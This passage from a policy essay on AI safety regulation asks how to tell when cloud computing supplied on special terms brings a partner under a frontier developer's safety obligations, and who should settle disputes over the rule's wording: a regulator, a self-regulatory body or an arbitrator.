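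Computing power is a harder case because Microsoft both develops AI models and rents computing power to other companies. A rule that counted every rental would make an independent AI laboratory subject to Microsoft's safety obligations because it used Microsoft's data centres. Counting only computing power supplied on special terms excludes a laboratory that pays the usual price under the usual contract. Large buyers often negotiate, though, and a volume discount alone should not count as special terms. The drafter could define special terms as exclusive supply, payment in shares, or rights for the supplier in the resulting model.

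When the UK regulator looked at partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers, it similarly asked whether an arrangement made the developer so dependent that the provider could influence or control the developer's commercial policy. That question suits a test of control, but it would miss a partner that receives large amounts of computing power and stays independent. Exclusive supply and rights in the model are also easier to identify from a contract than dependence is.

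### Deciding disputes

The parties will argue about words in each limb, such as "block", "research staff" and "special terms". If nobody has the authority to settle the argument, a developer can adopt the reading that suits it and release the model. The UK investigation took 15 months, which would be too long for a safety rule because a partner could train and release several models in that time.

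If a statute provides for advance decisions on partnerships, it could give the regulator 30 days to decide after receiving the contracts and a list of transferred staff. The company would be covered until the regulator decided otherwise, so delay would not help the developer. The regulator should also be able to demand documents from the partner, whose account might differ from the developer's. Similarly, OpenAI's early and later accounts of Microsoft's influence differed.

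Another proposal would give the task to a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules have the force of law. An article in Lawfare describes one that would bind all frontier AI developers and enforce its own rules. Developers could appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. Such a body could have the technical staff to judge whether a partner's model came from a developer's weights. But it would also decide disputes among its own members, and the article acknowledges the criticism that industry might capture it. A panel with no ties to any developer may need to decide who is covered, because every member company would have partners to protect.

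The parties to a private agreement would instead have to name an arbitrator. The arbitrator could order the developer to withhold its weights but could not require testing by a partner that had never consented.
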